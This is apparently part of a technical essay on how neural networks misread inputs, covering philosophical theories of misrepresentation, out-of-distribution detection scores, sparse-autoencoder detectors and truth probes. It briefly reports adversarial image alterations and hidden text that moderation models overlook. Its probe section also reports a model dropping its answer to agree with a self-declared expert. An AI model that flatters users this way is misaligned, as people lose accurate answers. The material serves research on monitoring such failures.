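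The third criterion is harder to meet. Suppose that a network follows the simple procedure except that it treats one odd pair of faces as matching when they differ. The network seems to misrepresent this pair, but the same procedure with a built-in exception for the pair describes the network perfectly. On that description, the variable means "the same, or this odd pair", and the network has made no mistake. Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation is possible only if there is a reason to prefer the simpler, less accurate description. The simpler description might predict new behaviour better, or the larger system might tend to correct the exception, as in Buckner's theory.

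A close fit between a procedure and a network's activations isn't enough to show that the procedure explains the network's behavior. Geiger and colleagues discuss a proof that, if researchers may use arbitrarily complicated translations between procedures and activations, almost any large enough network that solves a task implements every procedure for solving it. They accept such translations as a minimal notion of implementation, but argue that a good explanation should also predict how the network will handle new inputs.

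A good reason to call isolated exceptions errors is that leaving them out makes the description of what the network does simpler. Identifying one exception among 1,024 possible inputs takes 10 bits, and listing 100 unrelated ones this way takes 1,000 bits. But one short clause, such as "unless the letters are in soft shading", can cover any number of pictures in an unfamiliar form. The more systematic a failure is, the fewer bits it takes to include in the description, and the weaker this reason for calling it an error becomes.

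### The same weights and a smaller picture

Some picture models left out or misread a softly shaded phrase at full size but read it after researchers shrank the picture. This is a useful test of these theories because the weights were the same in both cases, so the models already had what they needed to recognise the letters.

On Millikan's theory, the parts of the model that write the transcript can do their job only if the states for particular letters occur when those letters are present. If other shapes trigger these states, the states are false. Leaving out the phrase is less clearly an error, because there may be no letter state to be false. The omission would involve a false state only if something inside the model meant "there is no other text here". Even without a false state, the encoder may still have failed in its function if training selected it for finding text in any form.

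Neander's theory is less likely to count the omission as an error. Training could favour only sensitivities that the encoder had, perhaps to letters with strokes of a certain width and sharpness. Large, soft letters may not have such strokes until shrinking narrows them. If so, the encoder did not have the function of responding to the large letters, and missing them was not an error. It would still misrepresent the picture if something other than such strokes triggered a letter state.

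On Buckner's theory, it matters whether the model could discover its mistake. A system that could shrink the picture, read it again and compare the two readings would have evidence of an error, if it had learned that shrinking doesn't create words. A model that sees the picture only once, with fixed weights, has no such evidence. Even the training that taught a model to read hidden text at full size relied on correct transcriptions rather than the model's own failed predictions.

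The three criteria distinguish having information from using it. Probes could detect from a model's activations that a full-size picture contained hidden text, even when the model failed to transcribe it. If the model doesn't use this information, the activations don't represent the text in Geiger and colleagues' sense, so they can't misrepresent it. Baker and colleagues describe a related case, which they call misuse and treat as another kind of misrepresentation. A person wearing prism glasses reaches to the wrong side of an object. The visual system still has information about the object's location, but the person uses it incorrectly.

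We can also say either that the picture models transcribe the text in a picture but make errors with large soft letters, or that they transcribe text whose strokes fall within a certain range. The second description is only slightly more complicated, and it correctly predicts that shrinking will help. It is arguably better if we judge by predictive value, and under it the omission is a limit on what the models read rather than a false reading.

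A wrong phrase is therefore stronger evidence than a missing one that the model erred by its own standard. It is not conclusive, because if the model wrote the phrase only because the instructions asked for a second one, it may not have had a false visual state. Both responses are still wrong for anyone who wanted to know what the picture contained.

### Patterns that people cannot see

A network may give an answer that seems wrong because it relies on a pattern that people can't see. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a network that has learned from labelled photographs to signal when there is a stop sign. It may respond to a very complicated relation among pixel values, which they call S. In the training photographs, nearly all the stop signs had S and nearly everything else lacked it. If someone imperceptibly alters a photograph of a stop sign so that S disappears,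 the network no longer signals, although a person still sees the sign.

Cappelen and Dever point out that this is a misclassification only if the network is a stop-sign detector. If it is an S detector, it was right both times. They think external facts, such as the network's causal history, determine which it is, and that its internal calculations can't. They also doubt that training gives much reason to expect S and stop signs to occur together in new photographs. This seems too strong for new photographs of the same kind, since success on photographs held back from training is evidence that the two still occur together. The doubt is reasonable for other kinds, including altered photographs.

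If S reliably indicates a stop sign in ordinary photographs, a network that uses S isn't misreading them. Similarly, a doctor isn't making a mistake by using a faint sound that patients can't hear, nor is a speech recogniser when it correctly transcribes words that people missed.

The difficulty arises when the pattern appears without the object. On Millikan's theory, the network's state means "stop sign" if whatever uses the state, such as a car's brakes, depended on signs being present to succeed. The state is then false when an attacker adds S to a picture of a tree. On Neander's theory, it matters why S was in the training photographs. If light from the signs produced S, the network responded to S as a means of responding to signs, so the state again means "stop sign" and is false for the tree. If S came from the cameras that happened to take most of the sign pictures, the signs did not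 cause it, and the state may mean only that S is present.

Buckner's theory would require a network that learns from its own predictions. If such a network predicted that cars would stop near the sign and they did not, the error would be grounds for revising its response to S. If S always accompanied stop signs, no prediction would fail, and nothing would lead the network to separate S from stop signs. The two contents would become distinguishable only once altered pictures were common enough to affect learning.

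An altered photograph also makes it harder to say which content its information supports. Among ordinary photographs, the absence of S may be excellent evidence that there is no stop sign. It may be poor evidence when an attacker has altered some of the photographs, while the visible red octagon remains good evidence that there is one. A network that relies on S misreads the altered photograph if the standard is what the photograph shows, but it has applied a rule that was sound for every photograph it learned from.

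## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting misreadings

Most detectors that developers run alongside a model measure how much an input differs from the training data, but users usually need to know whether the model has read the input correctly. A model can read or misread both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so an input can fall into any of four groups.

| | Read correctly | Misread or overlooked |
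|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A clear photograph of a cat, labelled "cat" | Any of the 127 training pictures, out of 50,000, that one classifier still gets wrong |
| Unfamiliar | A question in single-character tokens that Qwen-2.5 answers correctly | A coded message about "otters" that GPT-4 decodes as one about "others" |

The count of 127 comes from Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They define a model's scope as the inputs it gets right, and argue that a monitor should reject inputs outside that scope whether or not they resemble the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies the same distinction to systems that land aircraft by camera.

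One of Guérin and colleagues' classifiers labelled 93.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly. When they brightened the pictures in three steps, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%, with no obvious step at which the pictures became unfamiliar. Suppose a detector could still flag every brightened picture and no ordinary ones. Given 1,000 ordinary pictures and 1,000 from the first step, it would catch the classifier's 196 errors on the brightened pictures but miss its 63 errors on the ordinary ones, which are about 24% of all the errors. It would also reject 804 pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly.

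Guérin and colleagues simulated perfect detectors of this kind for 27 sets of unfamiliar pictures. Pictures of new classes should be the easiest case, because the classifier has no correct label for them, so every alarm is justified. The detectors still missed more than 7% of all errors in most experiments with new classes, because the classifiers also made mistakes on familiar pictures.

The swapped lamp is harder still. A red lamp is the same input before and after the electrician's visit, so any score computed from the colour alone has the same value both times. Such a score cannot reveal the misreading, however well it recognises unfamiliar inputs.

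### Four measures of unfamiliarity

Maximum softmax probability is the largest of the probabilities that a classifier gives to its labels. If sᵢ is the score for label i, it equals

maxᵢ exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

Developers take a low value as a sign of an unfamiliar input. They do the same with the energy score, which combines the label scores without turning them into probabilities:

log(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

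Scores of 4 and 0 give a maximum softmax probability of 98.2%, and so do scores of 10 and 6, because softmax depends only on the difference between the scores. The energy score also reflects their overall size, so it is 4.02 for the first pair and 10.02 for the second. This can help detect unfamiliar pictures, which usually produce weaker activations.

Mahalanobis distance compares the last-layer activations z with the average activations μₖ of each class k in the training data:

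D² = min over k of (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the activations of training examples vary around their class averages in each direction. A deviation counts for less in a direction where training examples vary a lot. With a single measurement, D is the distance to the nearest class average divided by the standard deviation. For this score, a high value is the warning sign.

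The likelihood of an input, p(x), comes from a generative model, which learns to produce data like its training examples instead of labelling them. A low likelihood suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

The fruit classifier from earlier can illustrate all of these except likelihood, which needs a separate model. It sorts fruit by weight into plums, which average 60 grams, and apples, which average 180. Suppose the standard deviation within each class is 15 grams.

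| Item on the scale | Answer | Maximum softmax probability | Energy score | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plum, 60 g | Right | 95.3% | 0.05 | 0 |
| Apple, 180 g | Right | 95.3% | 3.05 | 0 |
| Very small apple, 75 g | Wrong | 90.5% | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Very large apple, 400 g | Right | Over 99.9999% | 14.0 | 14.7 |
| Apple in ounces, 6.35 | Wrong | 99.7% | 0.003 | 3.6 |
| Melon, 1,500 g | Wrong | Over 99.9999% | 69.0 | 88.0 |

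The softmax probability and the energy score both rank the melon as the most familiar item, or tied for most familiar. Mahalanobis distance with a cut-off of 3 correctly flags the three unusual numbers. But one of them belongs to the very large apple, which the classifier gets right, and the very small apple falls below the cut-off even though the classifier labels it a plum. The distance therefore separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs (the rows of the two-by-two table), but not correct readings from misreadings (the columns).

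Softmax probability can sometimes separate the columns, because it is also low for ambiguous familiar inputs, where errors are common. Pearce and colleagues explain why it also works better in deep networks than the fruit example suggests. They report that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically improve on its AUC by only 1 to 5 percentage points.

### House numbers that look more likely than horses

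Likelihood once seemed a safer choice than a classifier's confidence, because a generative model learns the distribution of the inputs themselves. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) using Glow, a model that calculates exact likelihoods. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers.

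The results are in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the picture, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. The model trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464 on new CIFAR-10 pictures and 2.389 on pictures of house numbers. Each picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per picture in favour of the house numbers. A model trained on pictures of clothing also gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than new pictures of clothing, and two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 pictures a higher likelihood than new pictures of house numbers.

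A biased coin shows how this can happen even if a model has learned its data perfectly. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which takes 0.74 bits per toss to encode. A typical sequence, with 60 heads, takes 0.97. Typical sequences are individually less probable, but there are vastly more of them, so anyone who saw 100 heads would suspect a different coin. Nalisnick and colleagues traced the result in a simplified version of Glow to the averages and variances of the two datasets. This fits the coin example, because data that vary little can lie where the model's density is highest.

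By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is unfamiliar depend on two likelihoods:

P(unfamiliar | x) / P(familiar | x) = [p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)] × [P(unfamiliar) / P(familiar)]

A generative model trained on familiar data estimates only the likelihood p(x | familiar). Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that the ratio between p(x | familiar) and p(x | unfamiliar) is the principled score, and not just a fix for when p(x | familiar) fails on its own. But estimating p(x | unfamiliar) requires some description of the unfamiliar inputs before they arrive.

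*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives an example in which familiar numbers follow a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a normal distribution around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct model of the familiar numbers assigns −2 and 2 the same likelihood, although nearly all unfamiliar numbers are positive. This likelihood separates the two groups with an AUC of about 0.86, while ranking the numbers from lowest to highest gives about 0.92. The ranking does better because it uses the fact that unfamiliar numbers tend to be higher, which can't be learned from the familiar numbers alone.

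### Whether the scores answer the wrong question

*Position* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the published version of that work, mainly criticizes scores computed from classifiers. Softmax probability and energy measure whether the model is unsure which familiar label to choose, and Mahalanobis distance measures whether the activations are unusual. None of these scores measures whether the input came from a different distribution, and the paper argues that no adjustment of the formulas can fix this.

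One network was trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested on dogs. Its training had never required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and its activations for the two almost completely overlapped. Mahalanobis distance identified the dogs as unfamiliar with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Confidence failed for a different reason on familiar photographs that contained several objects, each with its own correct label. The model was uncertain because more than one label was correct, and its uncertainty separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUC of only about 0.6.

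To find out how much a better scoring formula could achieve, the researchers trained a linear classifier on activations from both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. A real detector never has both to train on. The classifier did much better than the standard scores but still couldn't separate the two groups completely, even when the activations came from a very large model trained on internet-scale data. Restricting Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions raised its AUC by more than 10 points on average, but the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse for others.

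Their language example shows that accepting an unfamiliar input is not always a failure. The model judged the relation between two sentences with 96.3% accuracy. At a cut-off that accepted 95% of familiar examples, it also accepted over 90% of the examples from each of two unfamiliar datasets. One of these, SNLI, has the same task and three labels as the training data. Accepting SNLI examples is an error if the goal is to recognise unfamiliar sentences, but if the goal is to catch misreadings, whether it is an error depends on how many of them the model answered correctly.

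Two common remedies have similar limits. Training a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on unfamiliar pictures lowered its accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones by over 10%. Adding a label for "anything else" works only if developers can collect examples like the inputs the model will later receive. A network that learned this label from cups and skyscrapers applied it to bottles and cans, but often not to hamsters and mice, which were more like porcupines, a class it had been trained to recognize.

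Some later work supports the criticism. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, examined 19 settings in which a classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs could recognise the unfamiliar ones with an AUC of 0.87 to 1.00. Detectors trained only on familiar inputs never matched it. But Balachandran also found that a faulty test can exaggerate the problem. One detector scored 0.326 at recognising office memos as unfamiliar, which is worse than guessing, because the model's training data included memos. Removing the memos and retraining the model raised the score to 0.911.

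Researchers disagree more about changes of form. Li and colleagues would rather have models cope with mild changes than reject them. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) replies that some changes leave a question with no reliable answer, even though the list of labels is the same, and that a detector should reject those inputs. Each position seems right for some inputs. A model should reject a blurred number that no one can read, but it should correctly transcribe a hidden web address that people can read. An unfamiliarity score can't separate these cases, because both inputs are unlike the training data. *TrustLoRA* (2025) adds that familiar classes in a new form are hard to distinguish from new classes.

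Unfamiliar inputs are still difficult to detect, even with newer models and detectors. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested detectors on 56 models and found that over 20% of the variation in results came from how well the detector suited the model. Training that made a model more accurate sometimes made detection worse. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) used unfamiliar pictures found in ImageNet's validation set. Every combination of a supervised model and a detector accepted most of these pictures at a cut-off that accepted 95% of familiar ones.

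The criticism shows that unfamiliarity scores offer no guarantee, but a score can still be useful if it correlates with errors. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves that the best rule for rejecting inputs must balance recognising likely errors on familiar inputs with recognising unfamiliar inputs. A single score for either ability is generally not enough.

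### Typos and active features

The scores described so far use a model's outputs, its last layer or a separate generative model. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for signs of unfamiliarity in sparse autoencoder features. The team includes some of the researchers who ran the noise experiments.

The researchers first trained a small language model on TinyStories, a collection of stories written by GPT-4 that should contain practically no typos. Every character was its own token, so a typo couldn't change how the tokenizer split the rest of the word. They then added one typo to each affected word by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one nearby on the keyboard, or changing capitalization. The number of different features active in layer 6 rose almost linearly with the share of misspelled words. When every word had a typo,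 it was nearly 30% higher than for clean text.

Typos also reduced the accuracy of larger models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. When 5% of the words in the questions had typos, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, GPT-4o mini from 82.1% to 74.9%, and GPT-5-thinking-nano from 91.3% to 86.5%. Most of GPT-5-thinking-nano's reasoning suggested that it had noticed the typos, so noticing an unfamiliar form did not fully prevent the loss of accuracy.

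Some of these losses may occur because typos make it harder for the model to recall answers it has already seen. On a version of MMLU that tries to exclude questions from models' training data, Llama's score fell from 53.7% to 46.3% with typos in 75% of words. That is about half its loss on the original MMLU with one-fifteenth as many typos. The two tests also differ in other ways that could explain the gap.

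The number of active features in Llama rose as typos increased. The researchers conclude that typos lead models to activate spurious concepts, but their results mostly compare averages at different levels of misspelling. These results don't establish that, among equally misspelled questions, the model gets more of the ones with many active features wrong. A high feature count is therefore evidence that an input is unfamiliar, but not yet that the model has misread it.

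### The energy score, term by term

To turn the features into a detector, the researchers defined a score that they also call an energy score, although it is unrelated to the one computed from label scores:

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

Here x is a list of activations, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i.

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder's dictionary describes the activations. The squared error is the sum of the squared differences between the original list and its reconstruction, and s is the median of this error on the autoencoder's training data. Dividing by s gives a typical familiar input a value of about 1, and an input with twice the median error a value of 2.

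The second term measures how rare the active features are. Let pᵢ be the share of training examples on which feature i is active. The surprisal of finding it active is log(1/pᵢ), and that of finding it inactive is log(1/(1 − pᵢ)). The extra surprisal of finding it active is therefore

log(1/pᵢ) − log(1/(1 − pᵢ)) = log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

With natural logarithms, this value is negative for a feature active on more than half of examples, zero for one active on exactly half, 4.6 for one active on 1%, and 6.9 for one active on 0.1%. If features were independent and either on or off, adding the values for the active ones would give the surprisal of the whole pattern, up to a constant. The researchers multiply each value by the feature's strength, so a rare feature counts for more when it is strong, and the sum is no longer an exact surprisal.

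Suppose that a clean sentence has a reconstruction error equal to the median and two active features. One has strength 2 and is active on 30% of training examples, and the other has strength 1 and is active on 10%. The score is

1 + 2 × 0.85 + 1 × 2.20 ≈ 4.9

A typo raises the error to 1.5 times the median and activates another feature, with strength 1, that is active on only 0.1% of examples. If the other features stay the same, the score becomes

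1.5 + 1.70 + 2.20 + 6.91 ≈ 12.3

Most of the increase comes from the one rare feature. Rare features may also account for most of the score in practice. Average scores in the small model were above 500, but the first term should be close to 1 for typical text. Either rare features supply almost the whole score, or the researchers scaled the error differently from the printed formula.

When 20% of a text's words contained typos, the score detected the text with an AUC of 0.815, compared with 0.762 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.573 for the entropy of the model's predictions. With typos in 80% of words, the figures were 0.999, 0.982 and 0.784. The score is good at detecting unfamiliar text, but a high score doesn't indicate what is unfamiliar about the text or whether the model has understood it. Shakespeare without any added typos averaged 600.4, higher than the 568.7 for stories in which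 half the words were misspelled.

The table shows how often the score was wrong at several cut-offs when 80% of words had typos. Each cut-off is a number of standard deviations above the average for clean text.

| Cut-off | False alarms on clean text | Missed misspelled texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 14.8% | 0% |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.2% | 11.4% |

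The best cut-off depends on how common badly misspelled texts are. Suppose there are 100 in every 100,000 texts. With a cut-off of two standard deviations, the detector catches nearly all of them but also flags about 2,300 clean texts, so only 4% of its alarms are correct. With a cut-off of three, it catches 89 and flags about 200 clean texts, so 31% of its alarms are correct. Even a correct alarm shows only that the text is misspelled, not that the model misread it.

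### Comparing two forms of the same content

A more direct test for misreading is to give the model the same content in a form it knows and compare the answers. For a picture that may hide text, the second form could be a shrunken copy. For rot-13 it could be the decoded message, and for a long number, the same digits grouped differently. Guérin and colleagues cite a related method for detecting adversarial pictures, which checks whether a classifier's answer stays the same when the image is altered.

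If the question has one right answer and the conversion keeps the content, a model that gives different answers for the original and converted inputs must be wrong at least once. Matching answers are weaker evidence that the model read the input correctly, since it may have made the same mistake twice.

Suppose a model receives 1,000 inputs in an unfamiliar form and misreads 200 of them. It reads the converted versions correctly 90% of the time, whether or not it misread the original. When it misreads both versions of an input, it gives the same wrong answer half the time.

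| Reading of the original | Inputs | Answers differ | Answers match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 800 | 80 | 720 |
| Wrong | 200 | 190 | 10 |

The false-alarm rate is 80/800 = 10%, the miss rate is 10/200 = 5%, and 190 of the 270 alarms (70%) flag misreadings. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag all 1,000 inputs, and only 20% of its alarms would flag misreadings. If the model misread just 20 of the 1,000 inputs, the comparison would, at the same rates, catch 19 and raise 98 false alarms, so about 16% of its alarms would flag misreadings.

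The miss rate is low only if errors on the two versions are mostly unrelated. If a bias toward likely words made the model repeat half of its misreadings exactly, the test would miss at least half of them. The two versions therefore need to differ in whatever causes the error. A second photograph of the swapped lamp would not help, but a thermometer on the machine would reveal the problem.

The conversion may also change the content. For example, a model that read SORRY ROBOT in one of İncidelen and colleagues' original pictures and HAPPY HUMAN in the small copy would have read a real phrase each time. The right response is to report both phrases rather than discard one as a misreading.

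A form that is easier for one model may be harder for another. For example, the Qwen models did better with the smallest versions of the moderation pictures, but Claude Opus 5 did worse. Developers therefore have to check that a model reads the second form better before they use it as the standard.

Above all, someone has to know a familiar form and how to convert the input to it. This is easy for a known distortion, but for an unknown one it nearly amounts to solving the problem in advance. One can try many conversions, but each adds false alarms. If five conversions each have an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance that a correctly read input triggers at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

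Suresh and colleagues provide a set of real questions about passages that come in two forms. SQuAD has the original text, and Spoken-SQuAD has transcripts of the same passages with speech recognition errors. Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the right answer to 60.0% of the questions when given the original text and 49.5% when given the transcripts. The form of the passage must therefore have changed whether the answer was right on at least 10.5% of the questions. Some of the errors on the transcripts may not be misreadings, because the speech recogniser may have lost the words that held the answer.

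The researchers then trained Llama to produce features for the faulty transcripts that were closer to the average for clean text. Its score on the transcripts rose to 58.3%, almost as high as its earlier score on the originals. But its score on the originals also rose, to 67.9%, so the gap narrowed only from 10.5 points to 9.6. Most of the gain evidently came from better question answering in general. If the researchers had tested only the transcripts, the method would have seemed to correct the misreading.

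### Asking for a transcription first

Another test is to ask the model to transcribe the input before answering. Someone who can read the unfamiliar form can then check the transcription against the input. If the transcription is wrong, the model has misread the input or failed to report what it read. If the transcription is right but the answer is wrong, the error probably arose later, as may have happened when GPT-5-thinking-nano noticed typos but still chose a wrong answer.

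A second model can also answer from the transcription alone. If its answer differs from the first model's, the first model may have used something the transcription left out, or ignored something in the transcription. This check doesn't need a person for every input, but it can't reveal an omission that affects both answers.

Transcriptions can omit text without any sign that something is missing, or include text the model invented. The models tested on shaded phrases did both. A correct transcription can also hide a failure to read the form. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, correctly repeated words from unusual tokens but couldn't judge their spelling.

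The test assumes that the model answers from the same reading it writes down, which may not be true. It also assumes that someone can check the transcription. If checking every input is impractical, developers can measure the error rate beforehand by converting random strings into the unfamiliar form and comparing the model's transcriptions with the originals. The measured rate applies only to that form, and the model may make fewer errors on ordinary words, which it can partly guess.

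### Comparing a probe with the answer

If a model overlooks the same text in every form it receives, its answers will agree with each other and its transcriptions will be blank. Its activations may still contain the missing information, as Peng and colleagues showed for hidden text using probes. A monitor could therefore raise an alarm whenever the model answers that there is no text but a probe of its activations detects some.

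Suppose the probe wrongly detects text in 5% of pictures that have none and misses 10% of those with hidden text. Among 10,000 pictures that the model has called free of text, 100 contain hidden text. The probe finds 90 of these and raises 495 false alarms. Only 15% of its alarms are right, but a moderator has to check 585 pictures instead of 10,000. Such a probe is better at finding overlooked text than at correcting misread text, because it detects the presence of text but not its content.

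Probes can also detect errors directly. Gorbett and Blanchard, in *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, trained linear classifiers on the last hidden activations and softmax outputs of three image models. The classifiers separated correctly labelled pictures from errors with AUCs of 0.941 to 0.973. The errors included damaged pictures only if the image model had mislabelled them, which suits the aim of detecting misreadings.

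The pictures that the model read correctly, however, all came from the familiar, undamaged set, so the data included no unfamiliar inputs that it read correctly. A classifier could score well on most of these data by recognising unfamiliarity alone. A stricter test would require it to separate damaged pictures that the model labels correctly from equally damaged ones that it gets wrong. The features that predicted unfaithful summaries in Gemma passed a test closer to this one, since all the articles were ordinary prose.

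*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor that needs no labelled errors. Researchers identify the internal features that a landing system's output depends on, and the monitor rejects any output produced without them. This could catch a confident answer when the system has overlooked the runway in a picture. It would not catch an error in which something else activates those features, as when noise in a photograph activates a detector for wrinkles.

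Comparing a probe's output with the model's answer works only if the probe responds to the fact in question, but probes sometimes respond to something that merely accompanies it. The comparison also requires labelled examples in the unfamiliar form, or at least good reason to think that a probe trained on familiar examples still works there. Someone must therefore already know that the form exists and be able to read it. If a message arrives in a code that nobody has recognised, there is no second form to compare, no one to check a transcription and no labelled examples. An unfamiliarity score may still flag the message, but it doesn't show whether the model has misread it.

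## Whether the model or the measuring tool is at fault

Suppose a probe trained on photographs to detect dogs from a model's activations outputs "no dog" when the model receives a sketch of a dog. The model may have misread the sketch. It may also have recognised the dog, in which case the fault is in the measurement. The model might represent the dog in a layer that the probe doesn't read, or in the right layer but with activation values outside the range in the probe's training data.

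When a sparse autoencoder processes activations from noise or scrambled text, it is similarly unclear whether the model or the autoencoder is at fault. Researchers can also mistake a network's errors for ambiguity in a feature, as *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* argues.

### Retraining, intervening and checking the answer

Suppose one activation is about 3 for photographs of dogs and about 1 for other photographs, so a probe for dogs learns a threshold of 2. Sketches lower every value by 1.5, so dogs produce about 1.5 and other subjects about −0.5, and the probe rejects every dog. A probe retrained on labelled sketches would learn a threshold of 0.5 and make no errors. The old probe's AUC on sketches is still 1, because dogs still rank above everything else. A fall in accuracy without a fall in AUC therefore suggests that the threshold is wrong.

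If retraining the probe on the same layer doesn't help, researchers can train probes on other layers and at other input positions. If all of these probes fail, that is evidence that the model lost the information, although a linear probe can miss a nonlinear encoding, as it did with the exclusive-or.

Even if a retrained probe detects the dogs, the model's later layers may still depend on the old threshold, in which case the model misreads the sketches. A researcher can test this by adding 1.5 to the activation and checking whether the model now answers "dog". If it does, and a random change of the same size has no such effect, the shift in activation probably caused the error.

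The table shows what to expect in simple cases.

| What happened to the information | Probe retrained in the same layer | Probes in other layers | The model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lost it | Fails | Fail | Wrong, except by luck |
| The model represented it in another layer | Fails | At least one succeeds | Usually right |
| The old probe was out of range | Succeeds | May succeed | Usually right |
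| Later layers ignored or misused it | Succeeds | May succeed | Wrong |

Ultravox belongs in the last row, since a probe identified speakers' emotions far more often than the model did.

### True and false statements in altered forms

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, used retraining on a large scale. They tested over 2,000 probes for telling true statements from false ones, using ten language models from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama and Gemma families. The statements came from four datasets, including True-False, which consists of simple claims about topics such as cities and animals.

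The researchers added typos or stray punctuation to the statements, translated them into French and Spanish, or rearranged them into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, as in "Much to learn, you still have." They also negated statements, which reverses their truth value.

To compare these changes, they needed a measure of how unfamiliar each version was to a model. They used perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is

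exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln P(token | earlier tokens))

Perplexity is the geometric mean of 1/P over the tokens, where P is the probability the model gives each token. If a model gives each of four tokens a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. If a typo lowers one of those probabilities to 1/512, the perplexity rises to the fourth root of 2 × 2 × 2 × 512, which is 8. OLMo's training data are public, so the researchers could check perplexity against them directly. Versions of the True-False statements with higher perplexity tended to contain word sequences that were rarer in those data, with a correlation of −0.69.

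The study used three methods to separate true statements from false ones. Two were trained probes, one linear and one a small neural network, that took the model's activations for a statement's last token as input. The third, P(True), used a prompt instead of a trained probe. The prompt contained six worked examples followed by a question about whether the statement was correct, and the method used the probability that the model gave to "correct".

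With Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 on the original True-False statements. AUC fell as perplexity rose, and it fell fastest for P(True). The neural-network probe also got worse on the other three datasets.

The decline varied a lot across models, although Haller and colleagues describe it as consistent. For the neural-network probe on True-False, it was steepest for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, and almost absent for Gemma-3 4B. On MMLU, neither Gemma model showed a clear decline.

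### What the retrained probes show

Researchers often train a probe on ordinary statements and test it on unusual ones. If it fails, either the probe or the model could be at fault. Haller and colleagues trained and tested their probes on statements altered in the same way, so the probes were not outside their training range. If typos had only moved the boundary between true and false statements within a layer, retraining should have found it. Instead, true and false statements became harder to separate.

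Negation shows why this precaution matters. Levinstein and Herrmann found that truth probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones. When Haller and colleagues retrained the probes, negation had no effect on AUC, so the earlier failure evidently came from the probes, not the model.

P(True), which measures the model's own judgements, also declined with typos and unusual word order, so those judgements got worse too. It declined on negated statements as well, although the probes did not. For negated statements, the activations still separated true from false, but the model made poor use of that difference in its answers.

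Success on a benchmark didn't guarantee stable activations either. The researchers selected the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in their original form. The probes' AUC started higher on these questions but fell at least as steeply as on the full set.

The experiment doesn't rule out that the models represented the truth of the altered statements at another layer or token. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer for each dataset using the original statements, then used the same layer for the altered ones. A model may need more layers to work out a misspelled word, so the difference between true and false could appear in a later layer than usual. They also used only the last token's activations, and Yoda's word order changes which word comes last. Training new probes on every layer and token would test both possibilities.

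Some of the content may also have changed, since a typo can turn one name or number into another and automatic translation makes mistakes. Translation barely raised perplexity, but it reduced AUC more than typos did for the same change in perplexity. This could mean that models represent truth differently in French and Spanish, that the translations contain errors, or that perplexity doesn't measure everything that makes a statement unfamiliar.

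### How far truth probes transfer

Retraining solved most of the problem for another kind of change. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues tested linear probes on five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind also worked well on the other four.

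In two other settings, these probes did little better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.55. In one, the model had abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers counted true statements as lies because such statements went against the instruction. A perfect detector of literal truth would have an AUC of zero there, so the probes detected neither literal truth nor obedience to the prompt.

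A single probe trained on all the settings together did well on every one. The information was therefore in the layer, and the original probes had failed to extract it. In the reverse test, a probe trained on the pretend-dishonest statements had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary ones. As with the swapped-lamp model, reversing its answers would make them more useful, raising the AUC to about 0.72.

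The researchers could predict almost exactly how well a probe would transfer. If w₁ and w₂ are the directions of two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, their measure is

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √((w₁ᵀΣw₁)(w₂ᵀΣw₂))

The measure is the cosine of the angle between the probes, weighted by how much the activations vary in each direction. It explained 98% of the variation in AUC, compared with 56% for an ordinary cosine. But researchers can calculate it only after training a probe on the new setting, so it can't give advance warning about an unknown kind of input.

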